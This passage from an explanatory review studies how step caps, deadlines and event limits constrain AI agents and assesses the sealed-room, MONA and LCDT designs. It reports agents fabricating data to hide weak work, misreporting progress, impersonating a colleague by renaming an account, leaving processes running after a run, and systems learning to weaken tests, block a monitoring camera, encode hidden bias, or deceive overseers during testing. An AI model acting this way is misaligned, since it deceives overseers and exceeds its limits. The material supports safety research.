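A spending cap also allows more work when prices fall, much as a thirty-day limit allows more when events speed up. OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Sol model in August 2026, after Lai and colleagues had finished their tests. At the new price, the same money would have bought about a quarter more work.

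### When a step cap stops the work

Most of the models in the CLASHarness tests could take up to 20 steps per task, a limit stated in their instructions. Reference solutions took between 7 and 18 steps, averaging about 10. To measure the cap's effect, Lai and colleagues ran six models on the same 600 tasks with caps of 20, 30 and 40 steps. The table shows results for four of the six models.

| Model | Tasks solved, 20 steps | 30 steps | 40 steps | Runs that hit the cap of 20 | Runs that hit the cap of 40 |
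|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.2% | 25.7% | 27.0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.3% | 26.0% | 27.2% | 40.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.8% | 19.0% | 29.2% | 66.8% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.0% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 89.2% | 44.0% |

A cap of 20 steps hardly affected Claude Opus 5 but ended two thirds of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs. With that cap, Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than the older 3.7. With 40 steps it did slightly better, and with 60 it solved 30.7% of tasks and rarely ran out of steps. So a developer who chose a cap by testing one model would have to test again before using that cap for the next model.

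The length of a run also depends on how often the agent fails. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. A step cap therefore tends to stop struggling agents, and it may leave a competent agent plenty of steps to carry out a harmful plan.

A step cap doesn't limit how much a model thinks between steps. Among the models Lai and colleagues compared, reasoning tokens per step varied about ninefold. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 13.5% of tasks on its lowest reasoning setting and 3% on its highest. On the highest setting, it got stuck in long loops of thought and repeated commands until its steps ran out. A more capable model could use the same freedom to plan each step very carefully.

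Most of the steps only gather information. About 73% of GPT-6 Astra's actions were opening images, reading files and searching messages, and about 19% were writing files or sending messages. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 56% and 34%. A step cap counts a look at a dashboard the same as a message to a customer, so each check leaves the agent fewer steps for other work.

Making checks free might help agents that already check their work, but it wouldn't make other agents start checking. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents tried to solve planning puzzles, using separate calls to inspect a puzzle and to change it. Every call used one unit of a budget, however many tokens it took. For a puzzle that took ten moves to solve, an agent had 30 units and needed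 only 25 to read the task, inspect the puzzle before every move and submit. The agents did not know how large the budget was, and one illegal move ended the run. They still made changes far more often than they inspected, and illegal moves ended most of the failed runs. The best combination of model and method solved at most 40% of the solvable puzzles this way, compared with 78% when models only had to write down a complete plan.

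### A round limit and a deadline together

An experiment with a game-playing agent shows how limits on rounds and time interact. In each round, the agent tried up to four moves, each in a separate copy of the game, and then chose which copy to continue from. The experimenters allowed it 36, 54, 72 or 108 rounds, with or without a 300-second deadline. A game that ran past the deadline scored zero. The table gives average scores for 2048, a puzzle in which the player merges numbered tiles.

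| Rounds allowed | Score without a deadline | Score with a 300-second deadline | Games that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 315 | 271 | 0% |
| 54 | 604 | 603 | 0% |
| 72 | 913 | 97 | 82% |
| 108 | 1,102 | 125 | 85% |

With round limits of up to 54, the round limit ended the game and the deadline made little difference. With higher limits, the deadline ended most games. Without a deadline, 108 rounds took an average of 465 seconds. On a computer twice as fast, they would take about 232 seconds, so most of those games would finish within the same 300-second deadline.

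The copies also make it hard to say how much the agent did. In one game with a limit of 36 rounds, it tried 144 moves and submitted a sequence of 31. The other 113 moves happened in copies that it abandoned, so they are not part of the finished game, but they helped the agent choose the 31 it submitted.

### Deadlines that agents plan around

An agent that knows its deadline can also change what it does long before the deadline arrives. Cole and colleagues ran six models on all 26 engineering tasks with eight time limits, from 1/128 of the normal time up to the full time. For a typical eight-hour task, the shortest limit is less than four minutes. Scores run from 0, for the starting design, to 100, for an estimate of the best attainable result.

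| Model | Share of time used, shortest limit | Share of time used, full limit | Score at 1/16 of the limit | Score at the full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 88% | 86% | 14.3 | 54.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 106% | 95% | 21.1 | 44.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60% | 75% | 9.5 | 41.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92% | 56% | 4.1 | 12.4 |

GPT-6 Astra kept working until time ran out under almost every limit. The two Claude models stopped earlier, after roughly the same share of the allotted time whether they had four minutes or eight hours. Astra did better than Fable 5.2 under short limits but worse under long ones.

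Cole and colleagues changed how long they told Claude Opus 5.5 it had, to separate the effect of the stated limit from the effect of enforcing it. On the aircraft task, runs with eight hours scored 14.3 points more than runs with four, although 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. With sixteen hours, Opus worked for an average of 8.9 hours instead of 2.5 and scored another 10.8 points. None of these runs reached its limit. Another model, GLM-5.3, worked for about 1.6 hours whether it had eight hours or sixteen, and its score didn't change.

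The aircraft task also had an event limit of twelve simulated test flights per attempt, and Opus always used all twelve. With limits of four or eight hours, it usually submitted its design within 20 minutes of the last flight, often with hours to spare, on the grounds that it could no longer check further changes. With sixteen hours, it spaced the flights about four times as far apart and kept working for a median of 2.6 hours after the last one.

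These results show that a stated deadline can change how an agent paces a task. They don't show whether the agent cares what happens after the deadline, because the tasks gave it nothing to gain later. A time-out only ends the run, so an agent with a longer-range goal would still have reason to act beforehand to affect what happens afterward.

### Agent time and human time

How much work an agent can do within a time limit depends on its speed, but few researchers have timed agents and people on the same work. Zora Zhiruo Wang and colleagues (2025) did so in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, for tasks such as data analysis, writing and design. Agents took 88.3% less time than people, making them about 8.5 times as fast, but they did worse work and sometimes made up data to hide it.

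The gain is much smaller when a person stays involved. In an early 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and took 19% longer when they could use AI tools. In a repeat that METR reported in 2026, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range of 38% less to 9% more. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI.

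An agent working alone at 8.5 times human speed could fit more than eight months of human work into a thirty-day limit. With a developer involved, at the 2026 estimate, the same thirty days would hold about 37 days of work.

The METR time horizon doesn't measure this speed, because its hours are hours of human work. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents that do long tasks, calls it "autonomy time" and distinguishes it from the number of steps a task requires. An agent working 8.5 times as fast as a person would take about three hours to finish a task that takes a person 27. An agent may also run for far longer than a task should take. The agent spent 22 minutes and failed, when a person could have asked Alex Turner for the code in a few minutes.

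The measure isn't a fixed property of a model either. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. The measure also covers ability, not goals. An agent that can only manage one-hour tasks could still work towards the same distant goal every day for a year if it saved notes between sessions. With one session a day, it could take 7,300 steps in the year without exceeding a cap of 20 steps per session.

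### Three ways past a step count

A limit on steps doesn't reliably limit events, though limiting events seems natural if a faster world packs more of them into each day. A step is whatever the harness sends off in one go, and agents have at least three ways to do a lot with a few steps.

**One script can contain many actions.** An agent that writes a program and runs it has taken two steps, even if the program sends 1,000 emails. The CLASHarness agents could also message a whole group with one command, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so 338 times in 600 tasks. A count of outside changes would include all 1,000 emails if the mail server kept it, but if the harness kept it by counting commands, the script would count as one change. Either way, someone would have to decide whether a broadcast to 50 people is one change or 50.

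Copies of an agent can share work, so fifty copies with 20 steps each have 1,000 steps between them. The effect of splitting work varies by task, though. Cole and colleagues compared one run at the full time limit with the better of two independent runs at half the limit, judged by the tests the agent could see. The two half-length runs together used about as much computing as the long one. Over 1,440 runs by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the single long run scored 5.7 points higher. The gap was 13 points on a task that involved training a language model, and close to zero on two others.

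The single run allows a chain of dependent steps twice as long in the same total time, and some work needs that. Sending spam or guessing passwords does not, since each attempt is separate. A cap per copy therefore restricts long, connected projects far more than crude attacks. A limit on outside changes would cover both if all copies shared one allowance, but whoever keeps the count would have to know which copies belong together.

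**A process can outlast the run.** Agents often leave commands running in the background. In a sample of runs given an eighth of the normal time, GPT-6 Astra did this with 31% of its commands and GPT-6.1 Sol with 37%. The OWE-Bench harness checks the time only between turns, so runs that it stopped had typically overrun by 4 to 15 seconds. An overrun like this is harmless in a test, but an agent could use its last step to schedule a program that posts a message every hour after the run ends.

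The harness can cause a similar problem on its own. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs by one team of agents. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had shut down the lead agent, and the harness then gave a final answer that no agent had written.

A count of outside changes would catch the hourly messages only if it continued after the agent stopped. Shutting down the agent's computer would end a program running there, but it wouldn't cancel an email the agent had already scheduled with a mail provider. Operators could give each run its own passwords and access keys and cancel them at the deadline. A leftover process could then keep running but could no longer log in anywhere that needed them.

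A limit that counts outside changes has gaps too. An agent can send one message that persuades a colleague to delete a database, and if only the message counts, the deletion goes uncounted. Counting the colleague's actions as well would let other people use up the agent's allowance, much as fast traders sped up the program that sold in proportion to market volume. The count also doesn't reflect the size of each change, so a £5 payment would use as much of the limit as a £5 million payment.

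### Who would keep the count?

The agent in the Alex Turner case would have kept poor records, since it kept reporting that it was waiting for Alex, whom it had never contacted. Other agents may be no better at noticing mistakes. Wang and colleagues had copies of Claude study 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

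The harness is better placed to count outside changes, but many harnesses don't record which ones an agent has already made. According to Wang and colleagues, when a run crashes and the software restores the agent to an earlier saved state, the agent can repeat actions it had already taken, including payments. A counter saved with the agent would also return to its earlier value, so it would count the second payment as the first. Ordinary software avoids duplicates by labelling each request and ignoring any label it has seen before. That doesn't work well for a language model, which writes the request again and may word it differently.

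Test environments can count changes accurately because their designers control everything in them. In CLASHarness, each command comes with a list of its effects, such as an edited file or a changed permission, and the environment logs those effects as they happen. Such lists are possible because agents have only 88 commands. Nobody has such a list for the open internet, where even looking something up can have an outside effect, since searching for a customer's name and address gives both to the search company.

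Outside services, such as banks, mail providers and chat systems, record what each account does, but only on their own systems, so an operator would need to combine their records to enforce one limit on the total. The operator would also have to identify accounts by something the agent can't edit. After the agent renamed its account, anyone who searched the chat records by name would probably have mistaken its messages for Alex Turner's.

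The last option is to have a person approve, and so count, every outside change. This is far less work than reviewing every step. A reviewer of the Alex Turner run would have considered two requests instead of 98 actions, and the request to rename an account would have looked odd. But if each agent makes five changes per task and each change takes a minute to review, 1,000 agents doing 20 tasks a day would need about 1,700 hours of review a day, or more than 200 full-time reviewers. The operator would soon be tempted to let a program approve the routine requests.

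Approval also slows the agent to the reviewer's pace, which makes a limit in days somewhat more effective again. It does little about finished work that an agent hands over. Of 896 attempts at the OWE-Bench software tasks that allowed this comparison, 134 passed every test the agent could see but scored zero on the hidden ones. If a company installed one of those programs, a person would have made the outside change, so the agent's own count of such changes would still be zero.

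## Limits set by an event or a step: the sealed room, MONA and localised decisions

Some designs restrict an agent's goals, whereas caps on steps, tokens or outside changes restrict only what it does. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger (2021) explain why time limits are an awkward way to restrict goals. Someone has to choose the limit, and they had "no idea how to estimate" it. A system would be of little use if the limit were too short, and might have time to deceive its overseers if it were too long. Even a well-chosen limit goes out of date if the world speeds up. Their proposal and two others rely instead on a sealed room, a single step or the decisions of other agents.

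### A room with one door

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter described a system called Boxed Myopic AI in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) and extended the work in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). The design is theoretical, and nobody could build it as specified because the system would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

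The computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The system prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. While the room's only door is closed, no information can leave. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the software first ends the episode by giving the system a reward of zero for every remaining step, then unlocks the door. The next episode begins when an operator returns and starts it.

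The system chooses its actions only to increase reward in the current episode. Its words can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the episode's rewards are final. Power outside the room is therefore useless to the system, however capable it is. The design specifies this goal directly, which avoids the mismatch Carlsmith describes between the episode that designers intend and the one that training enforces.

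Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. The rewards sit in a computer's memory, which someone could alter later. The system has to learn from experience where its reward comes from, and two explanations fit its experience equally well:

- Its reward is the number the operator types.
- Its reward is the number that ends up in the computer's memory.

These explanations differ only if someone tampers with the memory, which has never happened. But a system that adopted the memory explanation might try to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, they start a process that changes the stored number. The system would then have a reason to influence the outside world.

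To prevent this, the system starts out favouring models of the world that need little computer memory during an episode. Since nothing crosses the walls, an accurate model can treat everything outside as frozen during the episode and work out what happened there between episodes. A model in which rewards depend on later events outside has to keep track of those events during the episode, which should take more memory. Each extra bit of memory multiplies a model's starting probability by β, a number between 0 and 1. A model that needs ten more bits starts out 1,024 times less likely if β is 0.5, and ten billion times less likely if β is 0.1.

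### The theorem and its weak point

Cohen and colleagues call a model of the world "benign" if an episode's rewards, according to that model, don't depend on any outside events that the system's actions in that episode caused. Their main theorem is that

P(from some episode onwards, the system always plans with a benign model) → 1 as β → 0.

It rests on three assumptions. The truth must be among the models the system considers, nobody may tamper with the computer that runs the algorithm, and any accurate model that isn't benign must need more memory during an episode than the true model does. The proof then goes as follows:

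1. With enough experience, the model that the system considers most probable predicts the results of its own behaviour accurately. This is a known result about learning of this kind.
2. If β is small enough, that model very probably ends up using no more memory than the true one.
3. If the model weren't benign, it would need more memory than the true one, by assumption. That contradicts step 2, so the model must be benign.

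The argument depends mostly on the memory assumption, and the evidence for that assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated environments on a public leaderboard and found the smallest neural network that did well in each. The larger environments generally needed larger networks. But the environments were mostly unrelated, and the proof depends on a more specific claim, that modelling a room and the world around it takes more memory than modelling the room alone. They don't claim to have settled the matter.

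The theorem also describes only what happens eventually, and it does not specify how many episodes that takes. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the early period should be safe too, because the system would soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make plans there.

### What happens when the outside world speeds up

When a system has a ten-minute limit and an internet connection, faster replies let longer chains of messages fit within the ten minutes. In the sealed system, no chain can start at any speed, because the first message can't get out.

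Cohen and colleagues put a time limit on each episode in the sealed room so that it can't last forever. Extending this limit from ten minutes to a week would still give the system no way to influence the outside world before its rewards were final, but it would give the system a week to try to influence the operator. The operator's reading and typing speed limits the pace of the conversation, but a faster system could plan each sentence more carefully.

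The speed of the outside world matters if the room leaks. To benefit from a leak, the system needs a message to get out and its effects to come back before the episode ends. If the operator had smuggled in a phone, an hour-long episode would once have been too short for most replies, but it would have room for 60 if each took a minute. Cohen and colleagues also consider an exotic leak, in which someone detects the gravitational waves from the operator's movements. They dismiss it mainly because the waves are far too weak, but add that nobody would have time to build the detectors before the episode ended, a reason that would weaken in a faster world.

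### Cost, wrong answers and threats

Cohen and colleagues propose a room designed to stop leaks. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum between the layers, and types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the installation erases the computer's memory and blows itself up, with the operator inside. They think a country or a large company could afford this, and that the operator's job would be much safer than coal mining. The room might suit a few important research questions, but not a service with millions of users.

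During an episode, the system also can't do anything that requires contact with the outside, so in effect its cap on outside changes is zero.

Another problem is that the operator rewards answers that seem right, so the system has a reason to be convincing whether or not it is correct. Cohen and colleagues reply that a wrong answer isn't catastrophic, so people can keep adjusting the procedure, such as by asking in the next episode for the best argument that the previous answer will fail. They also suggest putting two systems in the room to debate each other, with both losing if the door opens early.

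This reply depends on how carefully people check an answer before they use it. Suppose the answer is a program with a serious flaw. The system had no reason to cause harm outside the room, but if the operator installs the program on thousands of machines that afternoon, the flaw may do its damage before the next episode starts. The faster people can put an answer to use, the less the room protects them from mistakes.

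The system could also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. Since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. Cohen and colleagues answer that the system can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat any threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. That seems right for an open threat, though the operator would have to give up whatever useful work the episode produced. Their answer doesn't help an operator who unknowingly carries out a harmful plan.

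### MONA: training one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a method that developers can use with today's language models. It is meant to prevent a form of reward hacking in which a system combines several steps, none of which would earn the high score without the others. For example, a system might first weaken a test and then pass it.

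Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action partly for the rewards that come later. MONA replaces those later rewards with an overseer's judgment, so it reinforces an action according to

reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step.

The overseer approves steps that seem likely to be useful later, so the system can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA gives the system an incentive to influence the state, reward and approval at the current step, but not any later state or reward. The system therefore still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step. The proof covers only the incentives that this training creates, and a model could acquire longer-range goals in other ways.

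They tested MONA in three artificial settings that made cheating tempting, and gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning exactly the same rewards.

| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Tests so simple that bad code passed them | Lower scores on its own tests, but better results on hidden ones |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan using only the new text | Summaries that hid the nationality in their tone | Decisions about as good as possible without knowing the nationality |
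| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | An agent that blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | An agent that pushed in one box |

In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality, and the trained system soon stopped triggering the penalty. But when the researchers gave it otherwise identical applications from a Welsh woman and an English woman, who both earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it described the Welsh woman's finances favourably and warned that the English woman had very little money left over. The system then used this difference in tone to make its decisions. The system trained with MONA didn't learn this trick, because MONA never reinforced a summary for the success of the later decision.

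These were small tests, and the two with language models had only two steps per episode. The box task allowed longer sequences, so the researchers could vary how many steps ahead the agent was trained to look. Cheating became more likely as that number rose. When they made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do well, but they could still find a horizon at which it did the task without cheating. This suggests one way a faster world could weaken MONA. If long-run effects become harder to predict, overseers will approve steps less accurately, and developers will be tempted to compensate by training over more steps.

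### Approval must not wait for results

Checking how each step turned out might improve an overseer's judgement, but it can also bring back the cheating. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues passed each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-making model and based approval on the resulting decision. The system quickly learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries. If the overseer waited for the real outcome of the whole episode, MONA would become ordinary reinforcement learning.

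Faster events make this mistake more tempting. A developer who would have to wait six months for results has to rely on an overseer's judgment, but if the results arrive in six minutes, it is easier to use them. The overseer doesn't have to be fast, because developers can collect approvals during training. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that one approval could even come from an entire research project.

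MONA can also make a system less capable. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that leading players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought could do only limited harm.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) follows up the box task. In the data released with the original paper, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. After MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with two trained models, one estimating the chance of good behaviour and the other the chance of cheating. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this result to too little training,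 since the agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn to cheat, so whether an imperfect overseer is good enough remains an open question.

### How much fits into one step

Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the system receives a reward, or a response from its environment that it could react to. By this definition, a script that acts many times is still one step if the system receives nothing until the script finishes. The script could read replies to its messages and answer them, so faster replies would let it complete more rounds within that one step. MONA's protection applies between steps, so it wouldn't stop the system from learning to cheat inside the script.

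Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make steps small enough to evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than any step that could do unacceptable harm. A developer could follow this advice by allowing one message per step. But if the developer defines a step as up to ten minutes of running time, MONA has a wall-clock limit again, and that limit will loosen as the outside world speeds up.

### Treating other agents as beyond influence

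A system that follows causal decision theory predicts what each available action would cause and picks the action with the best results. Shimi and Hubinger propose lonely causal decision theory (LCDT), which works the same way but ignores any effect an action would have on another agent's decision or on the system's own future decisions.

Suppose a purchasing system can email a supplier's agent, which would then book a truck. Causal decision theory follows the chain from the email to the agent's decision and on to the truck. LCDT cuts the first link and assumes that the agent will book a truck with some fixed probability, whatever the email says. The purchasing system then has no reason to send the email. In effect, it is limited to zero interactions, with no time limit.

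The purpose is to prevent deception. Shimi and Hubinger imagine a system that doesn't know whether it is in a test or in real use. If it misbehaves in the test it gains 1 point and its overseer stops it. If it behaves well, it goes on to real use, where misbehaving earns 4 points and behaving well earns nothing. Suppose there is one test followed by one real use, and the system misbehaves with the same probability p each time. Its expected score is

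p + (1 − p) × 4p = 5p − 4p².

This is highest, at about 1.56, when p is 5/8. A system that plans ahead would behave well in the test three times in eight, for a chance at a bigger prize. An LCDT system ignores the effect of its behaviour on the overseer, so it gains nothing by pretending. It always misbehaves, and the developers find out during the test.

Allowing even one interaction removes this protection. Shimi and Hubinger considered a version that cuts the links only after a chain has passed through N decisions by other agents. With N = 1, the system again sometimes hides its intentions in the test, and it has reasons to modify itself in several of their other examples. A developer can't loosen this kind of event budget gradually, the way they might raise a cap from 20 steps to 30.

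### What LCDT leaves out

An LCDT system can't even ask someone to open a door, because it assumes that asking makes no difference. Shimi and Hubinger suggest using such systems to simulate others, which requires no influence over anyone. For example, a system could predict what a person would answer after consulting many copies of themselves.

The method also needs a model of the world that labels every agent. If the model describes a human as mechanical parts and labels none of them as an agent, there is nothing to cut and the system may deceive that person. The method also allows long-range plans as long as no other agent's decision lies on the path, so a system could start up an automated factory for what it will produce in twenty years.

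Commenters on the proposal found further problems. An LCDT system designed to change what someone does could swap the wires behind two buttons, which changes what the person's choice leads to but not the choice itself. It might also burn a person's kite and still plan as if that person will fly it, because it treats the person's next action as something it can't affect. One commenter worried that the system would accept terrible harm to people for a tiny gain if the harm came about through their decisions.

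Hubinger accepted that the system's predictions would sometimes make no sense. In his view, LCDT is meant to expose a system's faults in testing, where developers can correct them, and doesn't have to make the system good. That is a reasonable goal, but it assumes the tests include the situations where the faults would appear. Nobody has shown how to train a language model to make decisions this way.

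Faster replies make no difference as long as the model labels the people and programs that reply as agents. But many of the fastest systems, such as the program that sold E-minis in 2010, are hard to label. An LCDT system would have no reason to set off that program and the high-frequency traders around it if it treated them as agents, but if it treated them as machinery, like a thermostat, its plan could include a market crash.

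### The same ten minutes under each limit

For each design, the table shows the longest chain of replies over the same ten minutes that could affect what the system is trying to achieve.

| Limit | What stops the chain | Replies take four hours | One minute | One second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute deadline with an internet connection | The clock | 0 | 10 | 600 |
| Sealed room | The door | 0 | 0 | 0 |
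| MONA, one message per step | The end of the step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MONA, one ten-minute script per step | The end of the script | 0 | 10 | 600 |
| LCDT, repliers labelled as agents | The first reply | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LCDT, repliers not labelled | Nothing | 0, but more after the ten minutes | 10, then more | 600, then more |

The zeros for MONA leave out the overseer's foresight. A MONA system may still send a message because an overseer expected good results from messages like it, so its behaviour can have effects far into the future that the overseer has chosen.

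Even the limits that hold have greater drawbacks in a faster world. During an eight-hour episode in the sealed room, outside agents who reply in one minute could exchange 480 rounds of messages, and the answer might be out of date when the door opened. The operator could open the door more often. Under the theorem's assumptions, this wouldn't give the system a motive to influence the outside world, since each opening ends an episode and settles its rewards. But the operator would have less time to check each answer before using it.
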